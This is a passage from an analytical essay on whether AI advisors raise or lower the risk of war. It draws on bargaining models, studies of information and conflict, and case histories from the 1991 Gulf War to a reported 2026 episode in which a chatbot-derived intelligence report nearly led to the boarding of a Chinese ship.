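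Jost (2023), in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China’s International Crises*, describes "integrated" institutions, through which the foreign ministry, the military and the intelligence services can all reach the leader and challenge one another's information. He expects more miscalculation where these channels are fragmented or each agency reports separately. Using worldwide data on such institutions from 1946 to 2015, Jost found that states' performance in crises depended on how these institutions were designed.

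Jost's work is the closest statistical evidence that better advice leads to fewer blunders, but it measures the quality of one state's advice without comparing it to its rival's. Leaders also choose the institutions that advise them. *Bureaucracies at War* argues that the institutions that produce the best information also give officials the power to punish the leader, so insecure leaders accept worse advice. Such leaders may also be prone to reckless wars for reasons other than bad advice. An AI advisor might give an insecure leader good information without strengthening his ministers, although whoever ran the system would gain influence.

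### Expected shifts in power

Testing the theory of preventive war requires a measure of what leaders expected. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimates those expectations with a statistical model of states' future power. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start one against it.

The expectations in this study come from a model rather than the leaders' own papers. Fast-growing states may also provoke attacks for other reasons, such as new territorial claims. If the result is right, though, leaders have been able to see ordinary shifts in power well enough to act on them. An AI advisor would then add little to what they know about a rival's economic growth, but more to what they know about hidden or sudden changes.

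*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) adds, from a formal model, that less probable but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. That description fits a possible breakthrough in AI better than it fits economic growth. The paper's statistical evidence, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, concerns a different prediction of the model, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. The two-prize example suggests why. B could not give A enough this year to prevent the war, but it was only 0.1 short and could have borrowed that against next year's larger share if lenders had offered reasonable terms.

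### From satellites to advisors

Among these studies, only Early and Gartzke's compares pairs in which one side had better information with pairs in which both did, and it supports the view that an advantage for one side makes conflict between rivals less likely. The secret-alliance study suggests the opposite for advantages that a rival cannot see. Which result applies to an AI advisor depends on what the advisor finds out.

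A government watched by satellite knows roughly what the satellite can see, because it knows where its own tanks are. The satellite reduces private information by giving the other side facts that this government already had. An AI advisor does the same when it works out from scattered intelligence how ready a rival's units are. But it may also find a flaw in the rival's defences that the rival has missed, or predict what a third state will do. The rival knows that the advisor exists but not what it has concluded, which puts the rival in much the same position as a state facing a secret alliance. The statistics therefore give some support to the view that advisors make war less likely when they watch for an attack, but very little when they forecast who would win.

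*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* is similarly cautious, treating the satellite study as weak support for a calming effect. The post argues that AI prediction will probably favour defenders over the next 5 to 15 years, mainly through early warning and defence planning. It acknowledges that public sources exaggerate this advantage, because states advertise defensive uses to deter attacks and keep offensive uses secret.

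Even with good data, the effect of AI advisors would be hard to detect because serious conflict is rare. Suppose that a serious dispute begins in one of every 1,000 pairs of rivals each year, and that an advisor gap doubles the risk. If 20 pairs had such a gap for ten years, the expected number of disputes would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. The chance of seeing no disputes would be 67 percent, compared with 82 percent without the gap, so a peaceful decade would provide almost no evidence about whether the gap was dangerous.

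When the starting risk of war is low, even a large relative increase can leave the absolute risk low. In the example above, the gap doubles the yearly risk for each pair, but only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. In their working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which uses scenarios rather than statistics, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms.

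## Wars fought with claimed information superiority

Case histories can show what a better-informed government expected from a war, which statistics cannot. Most of them involve the American and Israeli armed forces, which have long claimed to see more and decide faster than their enemies. Until recently their information came mainly from satellites, aircraft, intercepts and human analysts, but officials made much the same claims about it as they now make about AI. All the cases are wars or attacks, so they leave out crises in which the weaker side gave way, as Haiti's military rulers did in 1994 when American paratroopers were already in the air.

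### From lifting the fog to decision superiority

In the 1990s Admiral William Owens, then the second most senior American officer, argued that linked sensors could lift the "fog of war", a commander's uncertainty about where the enemy is and what it is doing. He predicted that American commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone" (*Military Deception*, War on the Rocks, 2019). An editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine claimed that the Air Force could already find and target "anything of consequence on the face of the Earth".

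The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Vision 2010*, published in 1996, turned this hope into doctrine. The chiefs defined information superiority as the ability to collect, process and distribute an uninterrupted flow of information while exploiting or cutting off the enemy's. Together with precise weapons, it would let commanders destroy more targets with fewer platforms and less need to mass troops. They expected an "order of magnitude" gain in lethality. They also wrote that nobody could eliminate the fog of war, and that technology promised less in cities and jungles, where soldiers have to occupy ground.

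In *Joint Vision 2020*, published in 2000, the chiefs added decision superiority, which means making and carrying out better decisions faster than an opponent can react. They warned that better information would not automatically produce it, because it also required training and organisation. The Pentagon subtitled its 2023 AI strategy "Accelerating Decision Advantage", and in 2026 Hegseth promised an "AI-first" force.

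A war can test three of these claims: that the better-informed side will find most of the enemy's forces, win with fewer troops and losses, and act before the enemy can respond. The lethality claim also implies a specific force ratio. Under Lanchester's square law, a First World War-era equation for battles of attrition, a side's strength is the lethality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A force whose units are ten times as lethal could therefore match an enemy about 3.2 times its size, since 3.2 squared is roughly 10.

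None of these claims is about how a war will end. Suppose that A and B again dispute a prize worth 1, with war costing each 0.1, and that A's advisor correctly gives A a 95 percent chance of defeating B's army. B's people may go on fighting after their army is defeated. If A then wins the prize only 40 percent of the time, A can expect 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.28 from war, and B would concede up to 0.48 to avoid it. But a leader who treats the advisor's correct forecast of defeating the army as the chance of winning the prize will value war at 0.85 and reject everything B is willing to offer.

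### The Gulf War of 1991

The American-led campaign to drive Iraq out of Kuwait inspired much of the doctrine. Coalition aircraft kept Iraq from scouting by air, so Iraqi commanders missed the movement of more than 200,000 soldiers to the desert on their western flank. After a long air campaign, the ground war lasted 100 hours. The better-informed side had badly underestimated its advantage. Many outside experts had expected thousands of American deaths, but the political scientist Stephen Biddle calculated in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that fewer than one attacking soldier in 3,000 died.

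The coalition was also less well informed than its victory suggests. At the start of the air campaign it had two nuclear sites on its target list, but inspectors later found more than twenty. Aircraft hunted the mobile launchers that fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, but the Air Force's own postwar survey found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed a single one. Some of the targets pilots hit were decoys or ordinary trucks. General Norman Schwarzkopf announced that the Iraqi army's way out was closed, yet nearly half of the best tanks of the Republican Guard, Saddam Hussein's elite force, escaped. President George H. W. Bush expected the defeat to bring Saddam down, but Saddam ruled for another twelve years.

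Biddle argued that technology alone did not explain the low losses. Some Marine units with older tanks and light vehicles also lost very few people. He studied 73 Easting, a battle in which American cavalry destroyed a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. The Iraqis had piled loose sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them in, which showed the Americans where to shoot and did not stop the shells. Their forward posts also failed to warn the main force. In computer simulations of the battle, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided these mistakes or if the Americans lost their technical advantages. Biddle concluded that new technology had made mistakes much more damaging, so the same equipment would achieve much less against a skilled enemy.

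His argument rests heavily on one battle and on simulations, but it implies that an AI advisor trained or tested on wars against inept armies would overrate its owner's chances against a competent one.

Saddam knew that the United States had better weapons and intelligence. In July 1990 he told the American ambassador, April Glaspie, that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. He expected the outcome to depend on which side was more willing to suffer, so knowing about the gap did not make him back down.

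### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the Pentagon tested the new doctrine in Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost about $250 million and combined real and simulated units. The American side, Blue, used a database called the Operational Net Assessment, which had a role close to that of an AI advisor. It described the enemy's politics, economy and armed forces as connected systems, so that planners could predict how an attack on one part would affect the rest. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who distrusted the doctrine, commanded Red, a fictional country on the Persian Gulf.

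Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack in any case and decided to strike first. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue could not intercept them, then attacked with cruise missiles and small boats. The simulated attack sank sixteen ships, including an aircraft carrier. In a real war, it could have killed more than 20,000 people.

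The controllers restored Blue's fleet and continued the exercise. They later made Red switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and forbade Red to shoot at aircraft carrying Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up his command, and his complaint that the exercise was rigged reached the press. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, denied that it was rigged. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, pointed out that the real units were available for only a short time, and that restoring Blue's forces allowed thirteen more days of experiments. Some defenders of the exercise also argued that the rules had put the ships unrealistically close to the coast.

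Refloating the ships was reasonable if the aim was to practise landings. The later restrictions are harder to defend, and the command acknowledged in its final report that these restrictions had in effect scripted the ending. Because the command had constrained Red, it could not use Blue's eventual victory as evidence that the doctrine worked.

The losses are weak evidence of what real missiles would do to a real fleet. Van Riper's reasoning is more relevant to the risk of war. Blue's database may have described Red's ports and power stations accurately, but Blue had not anticipated how its ultimatum would look to Red. To predict a rival's response, an advisor has to model what the rival thinks the advisor's owner will do next.

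### Iraq in 2003

The doctrine succeeded on speed, troop numbers and losses when the United States invaded Iraq the following March. It used less than half as many troops as in 1991 and captured Baghdad in three weeks. About 140 American soldiers died before President George W. Bush declared the end of major combat on 1 May.

Its claim about finding the enemy held up less well, at least for the soldiers in front. Early in April Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion of about 1,000 men seized a bridge over the Euphrates on the way to Baghdad. He later told *Technology Review* that he had received almost no information about what was defending it. That night headquarters warned him that one Iraqi brigade was approaching, but several thousand soldiers with tanks attacked from three directions. His battalion won anyway. Some of the missing information may have existed higher up without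 reaching him. If so, the failure was in passing it on, which better sensors and analysis at headquarters would not have fixed.

In *Toppling Saddam* (2004), Biddle and colleagues at the US Army War College drew on interviews with participants and visits to the battlefields. They again found that Iraqi incompetence had been essential to the result. Republican Guard units waited outside the cities, where aircraft could hit them. Irregular fighters charged armoured columns in pickup trucks instead of using buildings for cover. Biddle and colleagues doubted that the same methods would win with so few losses against an enemy who fought skilfully in cities.

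The forecasts of the war's length were worse than those of the invasion. In February 2003, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that the war might last six days or six weeks, and that he doubted it would last six months. In slides from August 2002, planners assumed that the United States would have only 5,000 troops in Iraq by December 2006. It had about 140,000 there that month. American troops stayed until 2011, and almost 4,500 Americans died.

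A better forecast of the occupation was possible without new sensors. Shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Eric Shinseki, the Army chief of staff, told senators that an occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, called such figures wildly off the mark. Shinseki had based his judgement on experience of peacekeeping, which was the more relevant evidence. A fast and precise picture of the Iraqi army may even have drawn attention away from that experience.

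Saddam also misjudged the war. American researchers who interviewed his officers and studied captured documents found that he had not expected an invasion to reach Baghdad, and that officers were afraid to bring him bad news. He had little ability to learn from his enemy's obvious confidence, although the bargaining models assume a rational rival would.

### Lebanon in 2006 and 7 October 2023

On 12 July 2006, fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, captured two Israeli soldiers on the border. Israel had spent years locating Hezbollah's medium-range rockets, many of them hidden in houses. That night its air force destroyed 59 launchers in 34 minutes. Lieutenant General Dan Halutz, the chief of staff, reportedly told Prime Minister Ehud Olmert that Israel had won the war.

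Israel had much less information about the thousands of short-range rockets in bunkers and orchards near the border. Hezbollah fired almost 4,000 rockets over 34 days, including about 250 on the last full day of fighting. One of its missiles hit an Israeli warship whose crew had not switched on its defences because they did not know Hezbollah had such a weapon. Biddle and Jeffrey Friedman, who interviewed Israeli participants for *The 2006 Lebanon Campaign and the Future of Warfare* (2008), found that Hezbollah often held ground and fought from well-concealed positions. It made fewer of the mistakes that had helped the Americans in Iraq.

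Olmert had demanded the return of the soldiers, a complete ceasefire, the deployment of the Lebanese army in the south, and Hezbollah's expulsion from the area. The ceasefire brought Lebanese troops south, but Hezbollah stayed, and Israel recovered the soldiers' bodies only in a 2008 exchange. An official Israeli inquiry, the Winograd Commission, found that the government had gone to war without a detailed plan. Israel's lead in intelligence did not deter Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, because he made an equally serious error in predicting how Israel would respond. He said afterwards that he would not have ordered the soldiers' capture if he had known it would lead to such a war.

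Hezbollah's next full-scale war with Israel went differently. In September 2024 Israel detonated thousands of pagers that it had secretly filled with explosives and sold to Hezbollah, then killed Nasrallah and much of the group's leadership. Two months later Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire on terms it had earlier rejected. This war is the strongest case for the view that better information can decide a campaign. It also fits the risk from hidden advantages in the formal models, because Israel reportedly set off the pagers when it did for fear that Hezbollah was about to discover them.

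In Gaza, Israel had a large lead in information and was still taken by surprise. In 2021 it completed a barrier around the territory with cameras, radar, underground sensors and remotely operated guns. Israeli officers called the eleven days of fighting that May the first AI war. According to Arab News, analysts who had produced about 50 targets a year reportedly produced as many as 100 a day with AI systems.

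Israel also had its enemy's plan, a Hamas document of about 40 pages that Israeli intelligence obtained more than a year before the attack of 7 October 2023, according to *The New York Times*. The plan described rockets, drones that would disable cameras and guns, and fighters pouring through the barrier. In July 2023 an analyst in the signals intelligence service warned that Hamas had held an exercise that closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but thought the scenario imaginary. Senior officials believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm, and six days before the attack the national security adviser, Tzachi Hanegbi, called Hamas very restrained. In the attack, Hamas killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

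Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was, since intelligence services collect many plans that nobody carries out. Still, Israel failed at forecasting Hamas's intentions rather than at collecting facts. A system that produced a hundred targets a day had no bearing on that forecast, and Israeli leaders may have taken their ability to hit Hamas as proof that Hamas would not dare to attack.

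### The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, said its scale was nearly double that of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003 (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*).

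Cooper confirmed the use of AI but did not name the systems. His spokesman told Manson that the tools first screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. Manson's unnamed sources identified the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that draws on more than 150 data sources, and Claude, an Anthropic language model that runs inside Maven. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* compiles reports that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them and recommended weapons based on stocks and past results. Systems from the software company Anduril were also in use.

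In a video on 11 March, Cooper credited these tools with "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", which is almost exactly the definition of decision superiority in Joint Vision 2020. He said they had cut work that took hours or days to seconds. The most specific claim of this kind came from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck 2026) reports that he credited AI with protecting American planes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, adds that, by his account, threat warnings that had taken 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit now took two or three seconds.

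These figures come from commanders with a stake in the tools, and nobody outside the military can check them. They are plausible, and a warning that arrives half an hour sooner can save a crew. But they measure how long a task takes, not whether the target was right or whether destroying it helped.

On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, and other reports give higher numbers. Press accounts blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its findings. *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (GZERO Media, 2026) cautions that people now blame AI even where there is no evidence it was used.

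Whether the war met its aims depends on which aims are counted. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* (2026) described shifting justifications and unclear goals in March, so there was no fixed forecast to judge the outcome against. Cooper used a narrow standard, saying that the United States had met its military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. By then American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets.

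O'Connor reports that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces in the region. The Strait of Hormuz remained effectively blockaded, and Iran was attacking the few tankers that risked the passage. President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to Republican losses in the midterm elections. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, the war had not ended, although the administration had repeatedly declared victory.

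Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when speed and scale did not bring victory. He said the targeting systems did not address whether more strikes would lead to success. Former officials also told O'Connor that the software had largely done what it was built to do. Two days before the war, Christopher Denzel made the related argument in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026) that headquarters are now short of the willingness to say no rather than of time.

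The war is evidence that a country can have a large lead in tactical AI and still forecast the war as a whole poorly. It does not show that AI made the outcome worse, because without AI the United States might have lost more aircraft and still faced the same stalemate. Public accounts of Maven and Claude also do not show that anyone used them to forecast whether Iran would give in, which is what a president deciding on war would most need to know.

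The American lead was also less complete than the first day suggested. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, Iran reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. Hours before the bombing, the Trump administration had announced a ban on Anthropic after a dispute over limits on military use. Commanders had come to depend on Claude and had six months to replace it, so they kept using it. Part of the American advantage therefore came from a supplier that the government was trying to remove.

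### Does AI favour finding or hiding?

The doctrine depends on finding forces remaining easier than hiding them. Christian Brose of the weapons company Anduril has argued that the world is becoming "one giant sensor" with nowhere to hide. Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, points instead to the use of generative AI to deceive the enemy's machines with false radio traffic, radar signatures and images. Corn adds that such deception could lead an enemy to bomb a place occupied only by civilians.

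The most detailed assessment is *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report published in January 2026. Burdette and six colleagues expect AI to help militaries find enemy forces by quickly combining data from many sensors, but think that forces trying to hide can remain competitive if they invest in deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes their main idea, a "fog of war machine", as software that would direct decoys, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, send fake messages, and sometimes reveal real units to add confusion.

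Their argument is partly mathematical. Combining reports from several sensors is an NP-hard problem, a type for which no known method always finds the best answer quickly. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are 10! × 10!, or about 13 trillion, ways to match the reports that belong together. With twenty objects there are about 6 × 10^36, so each cheap decoy greatly increases the number of possible matches.

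This part of the argument is weaker than it sounds, because software need not check every combination, and a good approximate answer is often enough to aim a missile. The other part is stronger. Reasoning cannot supply information that the sensors never collected, and a careful hider can leave two explanations that fit the data equally well. For the same reason, Burdette and colleagues expect commanders to keep leaving many decisions to front-line units, which know things that headquarters does not. Marcone's night at the bridge is an example.

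Past wars give the RAND view some support. Iraq's Scud crews in 1991 and Hezbollah's rocket crews in 2006 kept firing against opponents with far better sensors. But the 2024 pager operation shows that a hider can fail completely when the finder infiltrates its supply chain. The RAND report is also preliminary. One of its seven contributors, Edward Geist, had already argued in the 2019 War on the Rocks article that AI would help hiders as much as finders.

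If hiding keeps pace with detection, a better advisor will change its owner's estimates of victory less than its makers claim, and there will be less of the private information that leads to war in the formal models. The danger would then come from a government that believes it sees everything. Deception aims to create that belief, so a leader could think the enemy is in plain view when it is hidden.

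### The reply that campaigns became shorter

Defenders of the doctrine have a good answer to some of this criticism. Max Boot argued in *The New American Way of War* (2003) that the United States conquered all of Iraq in less time than it took to free Kuwait, with fewer troops and deaths, although the task was much harder. On this view, the doctrine was about fighting campaigns and succeeded at that, and its critics blame it for the political failures that followed. Cooper's claim of forty days in Iran is a similar argument.

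Comparing 1991 with 2003 does not isolate the effect of information and precision, because by 2003 Iraq's army had been through a defeat and twelve years of sanctions. Biddle's work also suggests that Iraqi mistakes caused much of the damage. Information and precision probably still shortened the invasion, and Biddle says that technology was necessary to the result, though not sufficient.

A shorter campaign can raise the risk of war by lowering its cost. If better information cuts A's cost from 0.1 to 0.02 while B's stays at 0.1, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.12. In the single-demand game with even odds, A gambles once the gap between B's two possible estimates passes a threshold. That threshold falls by the same amount, so A will risk war over smaller differences in what the two sides know. This holds even if the advisor is right about the campaign. If the larger costs come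 later, as they did in Iraq after 2003, the leader accepts the extra risk because the estimated cost of war is too low.

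## Cases of states misled by their own warning and analysis systems

Some warning and analysis systems have badly misled the governments that built them. Israeli intelligence discounted the signs of a real attack in October 1973. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence looked for signs of a nuclear strike that nobody was planning. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report about its cargo. Only the American error involved an AI chatbot. In the other two cases, people did most of the work that an AI advisor might do today, although the Soviets also had a computer model.

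### RYAN and Able Archer 83

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a closed conference of his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered them to work with military intelligence to detect the preparations in time. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

Officers abroad had to watch for signs such as lights burning late in ministries and unusual numbers of cars outside. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later published the orders with the historian Christopher Andrew in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions* (1991). Moscow wanted to know how much Britain paid blood donors, apparently unaware that they were unpaid.

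The computer model is known mainly from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. The model compared Soviet and American power using about 40,000 weighted data points. It fixed the American score at 100, and its users considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45.

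In Powell's models, a state that sees itself declining like this has a motive for preventive war. But the score was a poor guide to Soviet safety because it was based on the kinds of military, economic and political strength that had decided the Second World War. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had more nuclear warheads than the United States, and its safety depended on whether enough of them would survive a first strike.

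The reports from abroad were also unreliable. By Gordievsky's account, officers in London did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent alarming details because Moscow demanded them. Moscow took the details as confirmation and asked for more. By November 1984 the KGB's East German partners had a catalogue of 292 indicators. If each indicator looked suspicious by coincidence one week in twenty, about 15 would look suspicious in an ordinary week. An officer who reported only signs of war would report those 15 and omit the other 277.

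In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the steps leading to the release of nuclear weapons. It used new message formats and simulated a move through every level of alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, said that Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram during the exercise, wrongly reporting an alert at American bases. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness. According to documents the State Department published in 2021, fighter-bomber regiments in East Germany each received orders to load one squadron with nuclear bombs.

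Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, noticed some of this activity and advised against raising the American alert. The exercise ended on 11 November, and the Soviet alert ended with it. The board considered his advice fortunate but ill-informed, since he did not know how frightened the Soviets might be. It concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger".

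The historian Simon Miles rejects this account in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He argues, partly from Warsaw Pact archives, that RYAN was still under construction in 1983, that Soviet-bloc intelligence recognised Able Archer as an exercise, and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then a senior officer on the Soviet General Staff, later told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that he did not remember Able Archer. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 also concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, though the board criticised it as overconfident.

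The documents that appeared in 2021, after Miles's article, make it harder to describe the Soviet military response as routine. However, they concern air units rather than the leadership, and commanders may load bombs as a precaution without expecting to use them. RYAN clearly produced bad warnings, but there is little proof that anyone with the power to start a war believed them. Even if the model's score did fall to 45, the leaders who received it did not attack.

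### Israel before October 1973

Israeli military intelligence relied on the assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft that could hit Israeli airfields and Scud missiles that could deter Israel from bombing Egyptian cities, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Its officers called this assumption the Concept.

The Concept rested on good evidence. Ashraf Marwan, son-in-law of former Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, secretly gave Israel records of Egyptian leaders asking Moscow for these weapons. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his generals to prepare for a limited war without waiting for the weapons. The army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land on the far bank, where anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side could protect it. In 1973 Egypt also began to receive Scuds, which met part of the Concept's condition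 for war.

Egypt exploited the assumption by making its preparations look routine. Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff at the time, writes in *The Crossing of the Suez* (1980) that the army had called up and released reservists 22 times before the war. On 1 October 1973 it began a large exercise along the canal, which hid the final preparations. Three days later it announced it was sending some reservists home. Most Egyptian soldiers did not learn that the war was real until the morning of the attack.

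A forecaster who knew only that 22 call-ups had passed without war might use Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. It gives a chance of war at the next call-up of (0 + 1) / (22 + 2), or about 4 percent. If a surprise attack would do Israel 100 times as much harm as a needless mobilisation, Israel should mobilise whenever the chance of attack is above 1 percent, so even this low estimate would justify mobilising.

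Major General Eli Zeira, Israel's head of military intelligence, repeatedly described the chance of war as low. He had said the same in the spring of 1973, when the chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the country's readiness and no attack came. Being right that spring strengthened Zeira's reputation, but it was weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who always predicted peace would have been right in every month of 1972 and in the first nine months of 1973.

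Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote early in October 1973 that Egypt's military exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the warning on. King Hussein of Jordan had also warned Prime Minister Golda Meir about Syria's preparations. On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union flew the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. On 5 October Israeli military intelligence issued a long assessment that listed signs of an offensive but concluded that Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed and that war was unlikely.

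More data might have helped, because the historian Uri Bar-Joseph writes in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) that Zeira refused to switch on special listening devices in Egypt while his superiors believed they were working. Zeira has argued instead that Marwan was a double agent who helped Egypt deceive Israel. Bar-Joseph disputes this, and Marwan did warn the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, the night before the attack.

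The warning left Israel too little time to prepare. Meir approved a large mobilisation on the morning of 6 October but refused a pre-emptive air strike, partly because she feared losing American support. Egypt and Syria attacked at two that afternoon, when fewer than 500 Israeli soldiers held the forts along the canal. More than 2,500 Israelis died in the war, and Egypt and Syria lost many more.

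False reassurance may also have made the war more likely. Yigal Kipnis argues in *1973: The Road to War* (2013) that Israeli and American leaders passed up a peace initiative from Sadat in early 1973. Leaders who thought Egypt could not fight had little reason to offer it much. In Fearon's terms, they misjudged their rival's willingness to fight and so asked for too much. But the Concept was not the only reason for their caution; many Israelis also valued the captured territory for its own sake.

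The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, blamed Zeira's persistent faith in the Concept and recommended removing him and Elazar. It also called for more bodies outside military intelligence to assess the evidence independently. Israel still misjudged Hamas in a similar way before 7 October 2023.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the American military during the war with Iran. Four unnamed people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military then planned to intercept the ship.

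The information about the ship's manifest came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because readers had no obvious reason to treat the report differently from others. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had helped produce it, and discovered the error. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese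 Ship*, they stopped the operation before anything happened on the water, and the ship continued its voyage.

Much remains unconfirmed. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. TechRadar notes that it is also unclear which checks the report had passed and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error. A Pentagon official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Many outlets repeated the story without independently confirming it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), for example, relies on CNN and its four sources.

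The claim that the report "almost started a war" is also an unnamed source's judgement. The Maritime Executive expected a boarding to cause a serious diplomatic incident, which is more plausible. War would have required further decisions in both Washington and Beijing. China knew what was on its ship, or could have found out, and could have offered an inspection, though American officials might not have trusted the offer.

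### Tool, inputs or readers

These systems failed for different reasons. RYAN had a poor model and poor inputs, because Moscow encouraged its officers to send bad news. Israel had excellent inputs, but its analysts relied on an assumption that was no longer true. In the ship case, the chatbot apparently drew a false conclusion from real intelligence, though this is hard to judge while the cargo remains unknown. A better chatbot might have avoided the error. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", so using an official system instead of a public one might not have helped.

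In each episode, someone had knowledge that could have corrected the error, but it did not reach the people preparing to act, or reached them late. Gordievsky's colleagues in London doubted what they were reporting, but Moscow saw their reports without their doubts. Siman-Tov's warning never reached Elazar. The officers planning to board the Chinese ship had a finished report, and nobody had told them how much of it came from a chatbot. This fits Jost's expectation that leaders miscalculate less when agencies can challenge one another's information.

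The officials who stopped the boarding got to the underlying evidence in time because an interception takes hours to prepare. A commander deciding whether to fire at an approaching aircraft might have minutes. Some officials told CNN that analysts were already under pressure to produce intelligence faster because of AI, and Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* adds that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. These are impressions from people worried about the Pentagon's policy, so experiments are a better guide to how readily people trust automated advice.

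### A weak advisor trusted as a strong one

The game with a single demand shows why misplaced trust matters. A's chance of winning was either 0.4 or 0.7, and war cost each side 0.1. There was no war when B's advisor was right two times in three, because B allowed for the advisor's errors and A demanded only 0.6.

Suppose B instead trusts the same advisor completely. B will concede up to 0.8 when the advisor reports that A is strong, but only 0.5 when it reports that A is weak. If A still demands 0.6, B refuses half the time and they fight. If A knows how much B trusts the advisor, it will demand 0.8, which is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 to A, more than the 0.5 it could get safely. B again refuses half the time. In a third of these wars, A is actually strong and B fights because its advisor was wrong.

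B's advisor is equally inaccurate in both versions, but war breaks out only when B trusts it too much. Having the worse advisor is therefore less dangerous than not knowing that it is worse. B could overtrust its advisor even if it were better than A's. Israel probably had better intelligence on Egypt than Egypt had on Israel, and the United States was using some of the most advanced AI in the world when it nearly boarded the ship.

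Too much trust can also have opposite effects. A state that trusts a false alarm, like the report about the ship, may use force, while one that trusts false reassurance, like Zeira's, gives its rival an opening to attack. To know how much to trust an advisor, a leader needs a record of how often the advisor has been right about similar questions, and neither Moscow nor Jerusalem had a useful one.

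### How often such errors happen

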